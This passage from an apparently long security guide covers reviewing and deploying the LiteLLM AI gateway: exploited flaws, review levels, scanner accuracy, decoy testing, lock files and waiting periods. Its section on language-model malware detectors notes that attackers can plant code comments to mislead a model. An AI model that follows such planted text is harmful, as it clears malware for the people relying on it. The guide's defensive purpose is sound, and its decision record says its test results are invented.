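| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key | Commands on the gateway's machine | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | 8 June |
| CVE-2026-59822 | No key | MCP tools behind the gateway | LiteLLM 1.84.0 | 2 September |
| CVE-2026-48710 | No key | Pages protected by a check on the address | Starlette 1.0.1 | 2 September |

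*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found that a logged-in user could exploit a feature for writing custom content rules to run code with full control of the machine. On the gateways with a default key, anyone could log in and use this feature, which is meant to restrict the AI system, to take over the host machine.

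Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, reports that on 26 November the company VulnCheck listed two more LiteLLM flaws as exploited. One again involves commands in MCP server settings. CISA had not listed either flaw by early December, and Torres has not confirmed the attacks, so this evidence is weaker.

This doesn't prove that gateways have more flaws than other software. LiteLLM's popularity attracts both attackers and researchers, and a catalogue entry doesn't record how many organisations were breached. But the exploited LiteLLM flaws were in the code that checks keys and connects tools, the same code that makes a gateway worth attacking.

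### Three levels of review

The level of review should depend on what a process can reach. A process needs a full review if it holds credentials for several systems, reads other programs' traffic, changes what those programs execute, or controls limits and logs. It also needs one if it holds a single credential that opens data the company cannot risk losing.

| Level | What the process can reach | In the veterinary company | Conditions for admission |
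|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Several systems, other programs' traffic or instructions, limits or logs, or highly sensitive data | The gateway and all its packages; the coding agent; the customer-database MCP server; build tools that can read publishing credentials | A written count of its reach and a named person responsible; approval of one digest and its full package list; a check that the package matches its source; no unfixed flaw from CISA's catalogue in any package; logs copied elsewhere; a tested way to install a fix and replace every credential within three days |
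| Standard | One system whose loss the company could bear | The issue-tracker MCP server, with a token that opens only the tracker | A lock file with digests; a check for known flaws; a credential limited to that system; fixes for exploited flaws within two weeks |
| Basic | No credentials, no network, only the data passed to it | The date library in its own process | A lock file with digests; an automated check for known flaws; a test that the process cannot read keys or open a connection |

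The deadlines of three days and two weeks are taken from those CISA set for the two LiteLLM flaws. Strict review can do harm if it is slow. A month-long approval process would have left the SQL injection flaw unpatched for weeks after attackers began to exploit it. The company therefore needs a shorter procedure for urgent fixes, in which the developer examines only what changed and completes the rest of the review afterwards.

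The level of review a component needs can change without an update. If someone gives the issue-tracker server a second token that gives access to the customer database, the server needs a full review that day. The rule also requires a full review of nearly everything on a developer's laptop, since any program there can usually read the developer's keys. Twelve developers cannot review that much software, so it is more realistic to keep valuable keys off the laptops and run unfamiliar packages in containers without them.

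### NIST's definition and the Cyber Resilience Act

Parts of this reasoning already appear in official rules. In 2021, under a presidential order on cybersecurity, NIST defined "critical software" by its function. Software qualifies if it does at least one of the following: runs with or manages elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to computing or network resources, controls access to data, performs a function critical to trust, or operates with privileged access outside normal trust boundaries. A gateway that issues keys and controls who may use which model meets more than one of these criteria.

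The definition treats dependencies differently from the three levels. It also counts software as critical if it directly depends on a component with one of these attributes, so an agent framework that includes a gateway library would qualify. It less clearly covers the libraries that critical software depends on. A date library, for example, has none of the attributes by design, even when it runs next to the provider keys. The definition was written for US federal agencies, though other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. NIST advised agencies to begin with standalone software on their own premises and leave cloud services and development tools for later phases. The Trivy case is a good reason for a private company not to copy that order.

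The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory text ties the level of effort to the component's risk, much as the three levels do. It suggests checking a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running further tests. In March, a database check of LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have missed the two flaws that attackers exploited that spring, because nobody had published them yet.

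The Act entered into force in December 2024, but the due-diligence duty does not apply until 11 December 2027. The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and also inform affected users.

The due-diligence duty will apply to the veterinary company or not depending on what it sells. If EU clinics install its app, the Act covers the app and any remote processing that the company designed and the app needs to work, which could include the gateway. A gateway used only by the company's own developers is not a product on the market, so the company would have to set its own standard for reviewing it.

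## Reviewing a component before adoption

The veterinary company has to set its own standard for the gateway, and its developer has one afternoon to apply it. Suppose the gateway is LiteLLM and nobody has formally reviewed it. The developer starts with the questions that are quickest to answer, since an early answer can make the later work unnecessary.

### Whether the company needs it

According to its documentation, LiteLLM offers one request format for more than 100 models, with retries, fallback and routing between deployments. A program that calls one model from one provider needs almost none of these features. It can use the provider's own library or a thin client, a short piece of in-house code that sends a web request and reads the answer.

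The provider's own library is not automatically the safer choice. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python library from Mistral, a model provider. The attack did not affect users of the LiteLLM gateway because, according to LiteLLM, the gateway sends Mistral ordinary web requests and never loads its library. A thin client also avoids the provider's library, though it still depends on a general library for web requests.

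A company can also switch to a smaller gateway, but it still has to review the new one. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends any-llm, Mozilla.ai's own product, and argues that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package because no maintainer holds a PyPI token. The October attack on LiteLLM casts doubt on this, because LiteLLM no longer stored a PyPI token either.

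The usual objection to in-house code, that it brings its own flaws, is right for a full gateway. Attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM code that checks keys. A company that writes its own gateway also has to write code to check keys, and it has no outside researchers looking for mistakes. LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities.

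Translating between providers is also harder than it looks. In July, a LiteLLM update broke prompt caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. Prompt caching lets a provider charge less for text it has recently processed. Requests still succeeded, but LiteLLM reports that daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who noticed.

A thin client for one provider avoids both problems because it issues no keys and translates nothing. In-house code is therefore a good replacement for a library that only sends requests, but not for a server that issues keys and enforces budgets. The company should adopt the component only if someone can name a function that the company will use and that a smaller alternative lacks.

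If the veterinary company's appointment software uses just one model to word its reminders, that feature gets a thin client and its own API key with a usage cap. The 12 developers use three providers and need individual budgets, so the company continues reviewing the gateway for them.

### Listing everything it installs

A project's published requirements usually list only its direct dependencies. To get the full list, the developer installs the component in an empty environment and records every package installed. This should be done on a disposable machine, because some packages run code during installation. For a container image, the list also includes the system software in the image.

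A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a piece of software in a standard format that other programs can read. It records each component's name and version, and often its supplier, its digest and which other components it requires. The developer can compare the SBOM with a vulnerability database. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) is the July entry for the invented-credential flaw in LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, which has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. With a stored SBOM, the company can find out within minutes whether it runs an affected version.

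An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software, but a harmful component's entry can look normal. The October release of LiteLLM would have appeared under its correct name, version and digest, since the malware was inside the listed package. Tools that build SBOMs from package records can also miss code that a developer copied in by hand. A supplier can leave components out, and the Cyber Resilience Act only requires manufacturers to list top-level dependencies. The company should generate its own SBOM and ask the supplier about any differences.

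A long list of dependencies and known flaws is a drawback but no reason to reject the component. Adoption should stop if nobody can trace a listed package to a known project, or if attackers are exploiting a listed flaw that no available version fixes.

### Stars, downloads and Scorecard

Developers often judge a project by its GitHub stars, which are similar to likes. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within short periods. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in campaigns for 18,617 repositories. Most promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware, and AI projects were among the main beneficiaries of the rest. One malware repository had 111 stars,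 of which at least 109 were probably fake.

Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so a small project can buy a respectable number. But fake stars don't prove that a project is dishonest. Hao He and colleagues found them on many popular repositories, and inferred that the fake accounts had starred those repositories to look like normal users.

Other signs of popularity are no harder to fake. Anyone can inflate a package's download count with a script that downloads it repeatedly. Git, the system that records commits, accepts whatever author name and date the committer enters, so a new project can display years of invented history. A quiet issue tracker also proves little. In March, the attackers used a stolen account to close the public report about LiteLLM.

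OpenSSF Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation introduced in 2020, is a more systematic check. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) describes 18 measures, each scored from 0 to 10. They include whether the project requires code review, protects its main branch, runs tests and is actively maintained. A reviewer shouldn't count a score of -1 as a failure, because it means that Scorecard could not verify the practice, according to *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025).

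Scorecard covers practices that a program can detect in a repository, as *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) points out. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) matches the checks to the stages at which a supply-chain attack can occur and judges the tool adequate for assessing supply-chain security. That judgment is too generous for a gateway, because a protected main branch did not stop the March attackers, who uploaded directly to PyPI, or the October attacker, who had an owner's token and could turn protections off.

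The scores are also hard to interpret. One study of PyPI found that 75.9% of packages scored 0 for maintenance, so requiring a minimum maintenance score would exclude most of the registry, including small libraries that are finished. *DCI* (2026) cites another study in which each additional point of overall score was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The proposed explanation is that well-run projects attract more users and more people looking for flaws. The individual results can still help a developer decide what to ask. If a gateway project accepts changes without review, the developer should ask why before going further.

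### Release rights and past incidents

More importantly, the developer should find out who can publish a release, how many people must approve it, whether a thief could publish one with a single stolen credential, and who can switch off the approval rule. Outsiders can't see most of this, so the developer has to rely on the supplier's public documentation and its answers to direct questions.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows why the last question matters. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's stolen token to remove the approval rule. A reviewer who had asked only whether two people approve each release would have been falsely reassured.

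LiteLLM lists 17 posts under the label "incident-report". They cover outages and billing errors as well as attacks, and several explain in detail how the company's testing failed. A project with no such list may have had fewer incidents or may not have disclosed them. Checking whether a supplier finished the repairs it promised is more informative than checking whether it publishes incident reports. LiteLLM's failure to revoke the exposed master key counts against it more than the original mistake.

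It handles outside reports better. It fixed the SQL injection in a stable release before publishing the advisory. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff had an outside firm, Veria Labs, check the company's review of its last 20 versions.

LiteLLM now shares fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately before publishing them, because a public patch can show attackers how a flaw works. The veterinary company should ask whether it can join the group that receives them. If it can't, it will learn of a severe flaw at the same time as the attackers, so it needs to be able to install a fix within a day.

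A component that holds several providers' keys should not come from a supplier that offers no private way to report a flaw or will not say who can publish new releases.

### Reading four parts of the code

A gateway is too large to read in full in an afternoon, so the developer can search for the functions that read secrets, open connections, start programs or fetch updates, and read the code around them.

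To check how a component handles credentials, the developer traces a key from where it enters the program to everywhere it can go, including logs and error messages. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that a custom content rule could cause its gateway to log complete request headers, including API keys in plain text. The keys would then be visible to administrators in the spending logs and to anyone with access to the connected monitoring system.

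Every network destination in the code needs a reason. Checking them often reveals that a component can receive updates without a new version being installed. LiteLLM gateways, for example, can load their list of models and prices from a public repository. In January, somebody merged a malformed entry into that list, and gateways already in use fell back to an older local copy and lost cost tracking for some newer models. In February, reloading the list left some keys unable to use a new Anthropic model that their rules allowed. A change to a public file can therefore affect a gateway whose digest has stayed the same. The company should configure its gateway to use the copy of the list inside the approved package.

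Start-up code deserves a line-by-line reading because both LiteLLM attacks used it. Mozilla.ai supplies a command that searches Python's package folder for `.pth` files containing "import" or "exec". It would have found the start-up file in the second March release, but it would have missed the one used in October, `sitecustomize.py`, because it searches only files whose names end in `.pth`. The developer should search for both kinds of file and check any match by hand, since some legitimate packages also use start-up files.

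Compiled files limit this kind of review because they contain machine instructions that a person can't easily read. LiteLLM describes the October malware as compiled, but many legitimate packages also include compiled files for speed. Adoption should stop if the component contains a compiled file that the project's build instructions don't explain, or code that downloads and runs other code without checking a digest or signature.

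### How well scanners and language models find malware

Malicious-package scanners automate part of this reading. They look for patterns common in malware, such as code that collects passwords and sends them elsewhere. But harmless programs use the same functions, and a gateway normally reads keys and sends data over the network.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) used Python packages, including about 91,800 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless packages that a tool flagged.

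| Tool and method | Test data | Malware detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, flags any use of sensitive functions | npm benchmark | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog, written rules that trace data to the network | npm benchmark | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard, a language model that compares code with known malware | npm benchmark | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI, a language model that judges the code alone | npm benchmark | 44.4% | 0.7% |
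| GuardDog | Python benchmark | 6.6% | 1% (fixed by the test) |
| A trained classifier | Live PyPI releases | 83.3% | 0.9% |

GuardDog's two results differ so much partly because the tests covered different languages and the Python test allowed fewer false alarms. The npm benchmark may also have favoured GuardDog, because Guo and colleagues used it and a second scanner to locate suspicious code before experts decided which packages were malicious.

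Results on stored collections also tend to overstate how well a tool works. An earlier version of Montaruli and colleagues' classifier detected about 95% of malware in a standard collection but 69% in live releases. When the researchers disguised the malicious code, detection in the collection fell to 24%, and training on disguised examples raised it to 87%. In the npm study, one classifier's detection rate fell from 87% for malware published in 2021 to 39% for malware from 2023, as attackers began writing shorter and simpler code.

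Language models are equally uneven at detecting malicious packages. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) cites the original evaluation of SocketAI's method, which reported 99% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) on 5,115 npm packages and a combined score that implies it detected about 95% of the malware. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, using a different model, and their version detected 44% of the malware. Its prompts made the model recheck its own suspicions, which led it to clear packages it had correctly flagged, and it read at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard used the same model as the rebuilt version, GPT-4.1 mini, but detected more than twice as much malware because it gave the model examples of known malware for comparison.

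*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the alarms were false. GPT-4.1 made almost no errors, but the test used only one short file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. A model could catch all ten malicious packages and still miss a quarter of those it meets in general use. When asked to find specific warning signs in a larger set of malware, the models identified only 20% of the cases in which code ran on import, the method used in the first malicious LiteLLM release.

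GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Language models are most useful for narrow requests whose answers a person can check, such as a list of every line that sends data out. The developer should not accept a model's general verdict that the package is safe, particularly because an attacker can plant comments in the code to mislead the model.

### A hundred alarms for one attack

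Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious updates are rare. Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless packages, as GuardDog did in the npm test. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.025) ≈ 0.0036.

In 10,000 updates, the scanner would raise about 250 false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the one real attack, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

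The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The rate among the live PyPI releases was higher, with 216 malicious releases, or about one in 425, because they included packages that attackers had created for malicious use. Even at that higher rate, the classifier raised 781 false alarms and 180 correct ones. PyPI started a malware-scanning trial in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false alarms.

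A company has far fewer packages to check than a registry. Montaruli and colleagues also monitored the 584 Python dependencies of a multinational software firm, with the classifier set much more sensitively. It raised 46 alarms in 37 days, all false. If the veterinary company updates its gateway once a month and 30 packages change each time, it scans 360 updates a year. At a 2.5% false-alarm rate, it gets nine false alarms, which take about two hours to check at 15 minutes each, so the scanner is worth running. Someone should read the flagged code after each alarm. An alarm matters more for a date library, which has no reason to contact the network, than for the gateway itself.

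### Running it with decoy credentials

Next, the developer watches what the component does. The developer sets up a disposable machine that holds no real secrets and puts decoys where malware usually looks: an SSH key, an AWS key, provider keys in environment variables and browser passwords. Some decoys can send an alert when anyone tries to use them. A monitoring program outside the test environment records the files the component opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts.

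The test should resemble normal use. The first malicious LiteLLM release did nothing until a program loaded the proxy, so the developer has to start the gateway, send it requests, and then restart it. The developer should leave the machine running overnight, because the October backdoor contacted its operator only once an hour, and should watch the decoy keys for several days, because a thief may not try them immediately.

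Adoption should stop if the gateway tries to read a decoy it doesn't need or makes a connection that neither the documentation nor the code explains. A night without either is weaker evidence, because malware can wait for a certain date or stay inactive on a machine that looks like a test environment. Guo and colleagues found that packages using anti-analysis techniques were among the hardest to detect, with an average detection rate of 52.7% across the tools.

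### Conditions of approval

The conditions have to limit the damage from any malware the review missed. The gateway runs in its own container, under its own user account, on a server that does nothing else. A firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those to this company's three model providers, the gateway's database and the log server.

An allow-list would have interfered with both LiteLLM attacks. The March malware sent stolen data to a domain named after LiteLLM, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the same trick in the October attack. A person scanning a connection log might think such names are genuine, but a firewall that permits only listed addresses would block them. The list has to be narrow, because an attacker can also send data through a permitted service that accepts uploads from anyone. An allow-list will also break some features,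 such as LiteLLM's ability to download an image from a link in a prompt.

Each provider key should work only for the models the company uses and have a monthly spending cap. Temporary credentials, where a provider offers them, are better than permanent ones, but malware on the server can steal them too. According to Cornelißen, the October malware requested the server's own credentials from the cloud provider's internal metadata service. The container therefore should not have access to that service either.

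The gateway sends its logs to a separate server as it writes them, using an account that can add entries but not delete them, so someone who takes over the gateway can falsify new entries but can't erase old ones. One named person owns the approval, and a deputy can act when the owner is away or asleep, as LiteLLM's Docker Hub staff were in October.

The owner also keeps a list of credentials to revoke. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen, including those in environment variables and configuration files. The veterinary company's list therefore includes the 17 credentials that the gateway handles, the server's SSH keys, its cloud credentials and the log server's account. For each one, the owner records where to revoke it, who has permission to do so, what will stop working and how to confirm that the old credential fails. That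 final check would have caught LiteLLM's mistake in May by showing that the old master key still worked.

The company should run timed drills of the whole procedure. The three-day limit for installing a fix is too long when keys may have been stolen. LiteLLM learned of the October release about 80 minutes after the upload, which left roughly three hours before the first known use of stolen credentials. Two hours is a sensible target. The developer first stops the old server and builds a clean one, since malware still running on the old server could steal the new keys. Replacing every key is then safer than guessing which ones the attacker took. Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for every internal system and outside supplier.

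### The gateway's decision record

The record below applies these steps to the veterinary company. The facts about LiteLLM are real, while the test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | LiteLLM gateway, official container image, one release identified by its full digest |
| Decision | Approve with conditions for the 12 developers; reject for the reminder feature, which gets a thin client |
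| Need | Three providers, a budget for each developer, one place to revoke keys |
| Alternatives | Provider libraries would put provider keys on 12 laptops; an in-house gateway would need its own key checks; any-llm would need the same review |
| Dependencies | 150 Python packages, list stored with this record; no unfixed flaw known to be exploited |
| Supplier | Three malicious releases in two attacks in 2026, and one exposed key left active for months; detailed public reports; current release rights known only from the supplier's statements |
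| Code | Gateway fetches its price list from a public repository: use the packaged copy. Custom content rules can run code or leak keys into logs: switch them off |
| Scanner | Four alarms in 150 packages, all harmless on inspection |
| Isolation test | 24 hours with ten decoys; none read or used; one unexpected connection, to the price list |
| Conditions | Own server and container; five permitted destinations; capped provider keys; virtual keys that expire after 30 days; separate log server |
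| Revocation | Drill completed in 1 hour 50 minutes; repeat every six months |
| Owner | One named developer, with a named deputy |
| Valid until | The next release or 90 days, whichever comes first |
| Withdraw if | A decoy key is used, a blocked connection has no explanation, or the supplier reports a compromise |

A cautious reviewer could reasonably reject LiteLLM after three malicious releases in seven months. The case for approving it is that the gateway keeps provider keys off the laptops and the conditions of approval limit what another malicious release could do. That case would be much weaker if the company could manage with one provider.

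### What a small team can afford

In one afternoon, the developer might spend half an hour on the need and the alternatives, half an hour on the dependencies, 45 minutes on the supplier, an hour on the code, 15 minutes on scanner alarms and an hour setting up the isolation test. The firewall, the log server and the first revocation drill could take another two days, though later releases can reuse nearly all of that work.

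If time runs short, the company should put the conditions in place first and shorten the code reading. A developer with an hour can easily miss well-hidden malware, but a spending cap limits the bill whether or not anyone finds it. The company can also skip Scorecard, since its results rarely settle the decision. A company that can't spare the two days can still reduce what it has to protect by giving the gateway one provider key with a low cap and keeping customer data out of the prompts that pass through it.

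## Pinning, lock files and waiting periods

The decision record approves one LiteLLM release and identifies it by its digest. That approval has little effect unless the commands that install LiteLLM can install only that release, and many installation commands are much less strict.

### How an installer chooses a file

When a developer runs `pip install litellm` on a new machine, pip gets a list of LiteLLM's versions and their files from PyPI. It drops the files that don't suit the machine's operating system or Python version, then downloads one file from the highest remaining version. It reads LiteLLM's list of dependencies, chooses their versions in the same way and installs the whole set. A range such as `litellm>=1.80,<2` only shortens the list of candidates, so anyone who can publish a higher version within the range decides what the next new machine will run.

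Requesting an exact version, written `litellm==1.82.6`, takes that decision away from the publisher. With this request, pip would have ignored both malicious March releases. But a version is a set of files, often one for each operating system, and pip picks the file that best fits the machine. PyPI doesn't let publishers replace a file, but they can add one to an existing version. Someone with a stolen publishing token could add a file that fits the company's Linux server better than the original, and pip would choose it.

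If the request also lists digests, pip computes the digest of each file it downloads and stops when the result isn't on the list.

| Request | What pip accepts | What someone with a stolen publishing token can do |
|---|---|---|
| `litellm` or a range | The highest suitable version | Publish a higher version |
| `litellm==1.82.6` | Any suitable file in that version, and the highest allowed version of each dependency | Add a file to that version, if PyPI still accepts one; publish a new version of a dependency |
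| Every package with its version and digest | Only the listed files | Nothing, until the company updates the list |

### Lock files and transitive dependencies

A team that pins only LiteLLM can still receive new versions of its dependencies, and LiteLLM is often a dependency of other projects. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists nine projects that depend on it directly, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and DSPy. In March, a team that had pinned its framework to an exact version could still have received the malicious version of LiteLLM if the framework accepted any recent LiteLLM version.

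Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM. About 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. Library developers have good reason to accept a range of versions, because two libraries that require different exact versions of a third cannot run in the same Python environment. The team that builds the final application has to fix the versions.

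It does so with a lock file. For pip, the separate tool pip-tools can write one:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

The first command reads a short list of direct dependencies and writes out every package with its version and digests. The second refuses any package without a digest. The equivalent commands for uv, a newer installer, are:

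```
uv lock
uv sync --locked
```

With `--locked`, uv stops if the lock file no longer matches the project's stated requirements.

Many developers use `pip freeze` instead, but its output has no digests, so the next machine may accept a different file under the same version number. It also lists packages only after they are installed, when a start-up file like those in the LiteLLM attacks may already have run. A newer command, `pip lock`, writes a lock file in a standard format, though PyPI describes the command as experimental. Willison ran it for two packages and got 519 lines, so a reviewer needs a tool to compare one lock file with the next.

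A lock file records whatever versions the installer chose when the file was created. A company that ran `uv lock` at noon UTC on 24 March could have recorded the malicious LiteLLM with a valid digest. Three days later, LiteLLM published the digests of the releases it had audited, so companies could check their lock files against them.

Automatic updates can also undo the protection. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, proposes changes to a project's dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of Dependabot schedules were daily. Third-party tools merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals automatically. If a program rewrites the lock file every day and nobody reads the changes, the project is nearly as exposed as one with an open version range.

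### New files in old releases

Pinning an exact version does not stop new files from being added to that release later. PyPI now limits this risk by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Larson, 2026, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*). PyPI knows of no attack that added files to an old release. The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks in March revived an older discussion of the rule, and PyPI merged the change on 8 July.

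The delay was allowed because some projects add a compatible file to an existing release when a new version of Python comes out. Larson reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on Python's forum, includes a wider count of projects that added any file to an existing release over roughly a year. 1,295 projects had done so after 14 days or more, and 2,008 after three days or more, so a stricter limit would have interrupted more legitimate work.

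Digests are still necessary under the rule. If the veterinary company pins a three-day-old release by version number alone, an attacker has 11 more days to add a file to it. Larson also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because PyPI has no official way to check whether a release has closed, a feature that depends on a future upload system. SecurityWeek reports that enforcement also has to wait for that system, but PyPI's own post says it is already rejecting late uploads.

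### Container tags and image digests

The veterinary company runs LiteLLM from a container image, where version names offer even less protection. Unless the registry forbids it, a publisher can point an existing tag at a different image. This applies to tags that look exact, such as `v1.106.2`, as well as to `latest`. The company should therefore put the digest in its configuration:

```
image: ghcr.io/berriai/litellm@sha256:<digest of the approved image>
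```

This digest covers the gateway, its 150 Python packages and the system files in the image, so the company doesn't need a separate lock file to run the gateway. The digest doesn't cover anything the gateway downloads after it starts, such as LiteLLM's price list.

### How many March installs took the newest version

PyPI used the March attack to estimate how many LiteLLM installs were unpinned. It counted about 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 152 minutes and compared them with the usual rate for all versions:

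119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 783 malicious downloads a minute

783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.46

By this estimate, about 46% of installs fetched the latest version. PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%, partly because the usual download rate is approximate. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,490 to 1,980 a minute, which puts the share between 39% and 53%.

The calculation assumes that those two and a half hours on a Tuesday were as busy as an average part of the week, and that each malicious download replaced a normal install. The share would look too high if security researchers downloaded the package to study it, or if build servers crashed because of the malware and downloaded it again.

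Hnyk separately counted 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,022 a minute. That is 60% of the usual rate, a higher share than in the other count. Both counts could be right if downloads slowed after the first hour, perhaps because mirrors fetch new releases immediately. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than roughly half of downloads, and a few companies with busy build servers could account for much of that half.

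### What "Pinning Is Futile" found

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) found in *Pinning Is Futile* that pinning only direct dependencies to exact versions, a common practice, barely helps. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, and reconstructed what npm would have installed for each on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned, assuming in both cases that developers made no updates by hand.

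One study measured exposure to malicious updates by counting floating links, which are the places in a project's full set of dependencies where one package accepts a range of versions of another.

| Average per project | Original requirements | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating links | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
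| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the floating links and left projects with about a quarter more vulnerable dependencies. The effect depended on size. In the study's statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating links by about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages).

For 150 packages, the number in the veterinary company's gateway, the reduction is about 9%. The benefit disappears at 498 packages, and beyond that pinning increases the number of floating links. About 26% of the GitHub projects were that large.

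The increase comes from the way npm resolves conflicts. If two packages need different versions of a third, npm installs both versions, and each copy can bring in more packages with open version ranges. More pins therefore mean more conflicts and more copies. Pip allows only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning in such systems to have little benefit but not to increase exposure. Pinning there does mean more time spent resolving conflicts.

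Despite what its title may suggest, the study recommends lock files for applications, because they fix the versions of transitive dependencies too. Among the GitHub projects, 44% had one. The study's measure treats all floating links as equal, so pinning LiteLLM lowers a project's count by only one, even though the March attackers used that link.

The study also simulated a shared defence for npm in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pin their direct dependencies and review each update. This would reduce the spread of a malicious update by about 30% on average. The reduction would reach about 76% if npm let those packages pass on a complete lock file to their users, which it does not. Both figures assume that the maintainers review every update immediately and never miss malware, so the real reductions would be smaller.

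### One, three or seven days

Pinning controls when a company changes versions, and a waiting period keeps it from changing to a version that few people have examined. The settings below refuse anything less than three days old:

```
# pip 26.1 or later, in ~/.config/pip/pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D

# uv 0.9.17 or later, in pyproject.toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI recommends applying the waiting period to a developer's whole machine, where it also covers packages that a coding agent installs with pip or uv. It's worth testing the setting. Willison set a four-day wait, asked pip for a package whose newest version was three days old, and received the previous version, as expected. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose Dependabot file looked correct but delayed nothing, because it contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`.

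Neither setting applies to container images. Dependabot can wait before proposing new images, but a company that updates by hand has to check the publication date itself.

A one-day wait would have kept out all the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx packages, since the longest any of them stayed on PyPI was 3 hours and 42 minutes, for telnyx. According to the *Python Developer Tooling Handbook*, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times are counted from the report, however, and malware can be on PyPI for hours or longer before anyone notices it.

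Waiting leaves the company exposed when the new version fixes a security flaw. Attackers were exploiting LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw 36 hours after its disclosure. The table is based on the assumptions that a project publishes a fix and its advisory together and that the company installs the fix as soon as the wait ends.

| Waiting period | Margin over telnyx's exposure | Installation compared with attacks at 36 hours |
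|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 h 18 min | 12 hours before |
| Three days | 68 h 18 min | 36 hours after |
| Seven days | 164 h 18 min | 5.5 days after |

If a project releases the fix before the advisory, as LiteLLM did with that flaw, part of the wait has already passed when attackers learn of the problem. A company with a three-day wait would have installed the fix before the attacks began if it had come out at least a day and a half before the advisory.

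A one-day waiting period would have been enough to avoid the LiteLLM and telnyx malware, but it leaves little time to catch malware published on a Friday evening. GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, with no delay for security updates. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026) quotes GitHub's reasoning that three days covers the period in which most attacks occur without delaying updates longer than necessary.

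Developers who chose their own setting usually waited longer. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64.3% were seven days. But 43 of the 75 projects that adopted a waiting period purely for security were responding to a warning from an automated checker, so the choice of seven days may reflect the tool more than any calculation. The study did not measure how many attacks the delays stopped.

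Three days is a reasonable wait for the veterinary company's ordinary updates. A longer wait, applied mechanically, can select a version with a bug that has already been fixed. LiteLLM marked version 1.100.0 as stable around 5 September with a fault that used up a server's memory under certain conditions, and published the fix, version 1.100.1, on 9 September. On 12 September, a seven-day rule would have rejected the fixed version as too new and selected the faulty one, if it was still available. Waiting protects against malware because registries remove it, but they usually leave versions with ordinary bugs in place, so someone still has to read the release notes.

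### When the new version is a security fix

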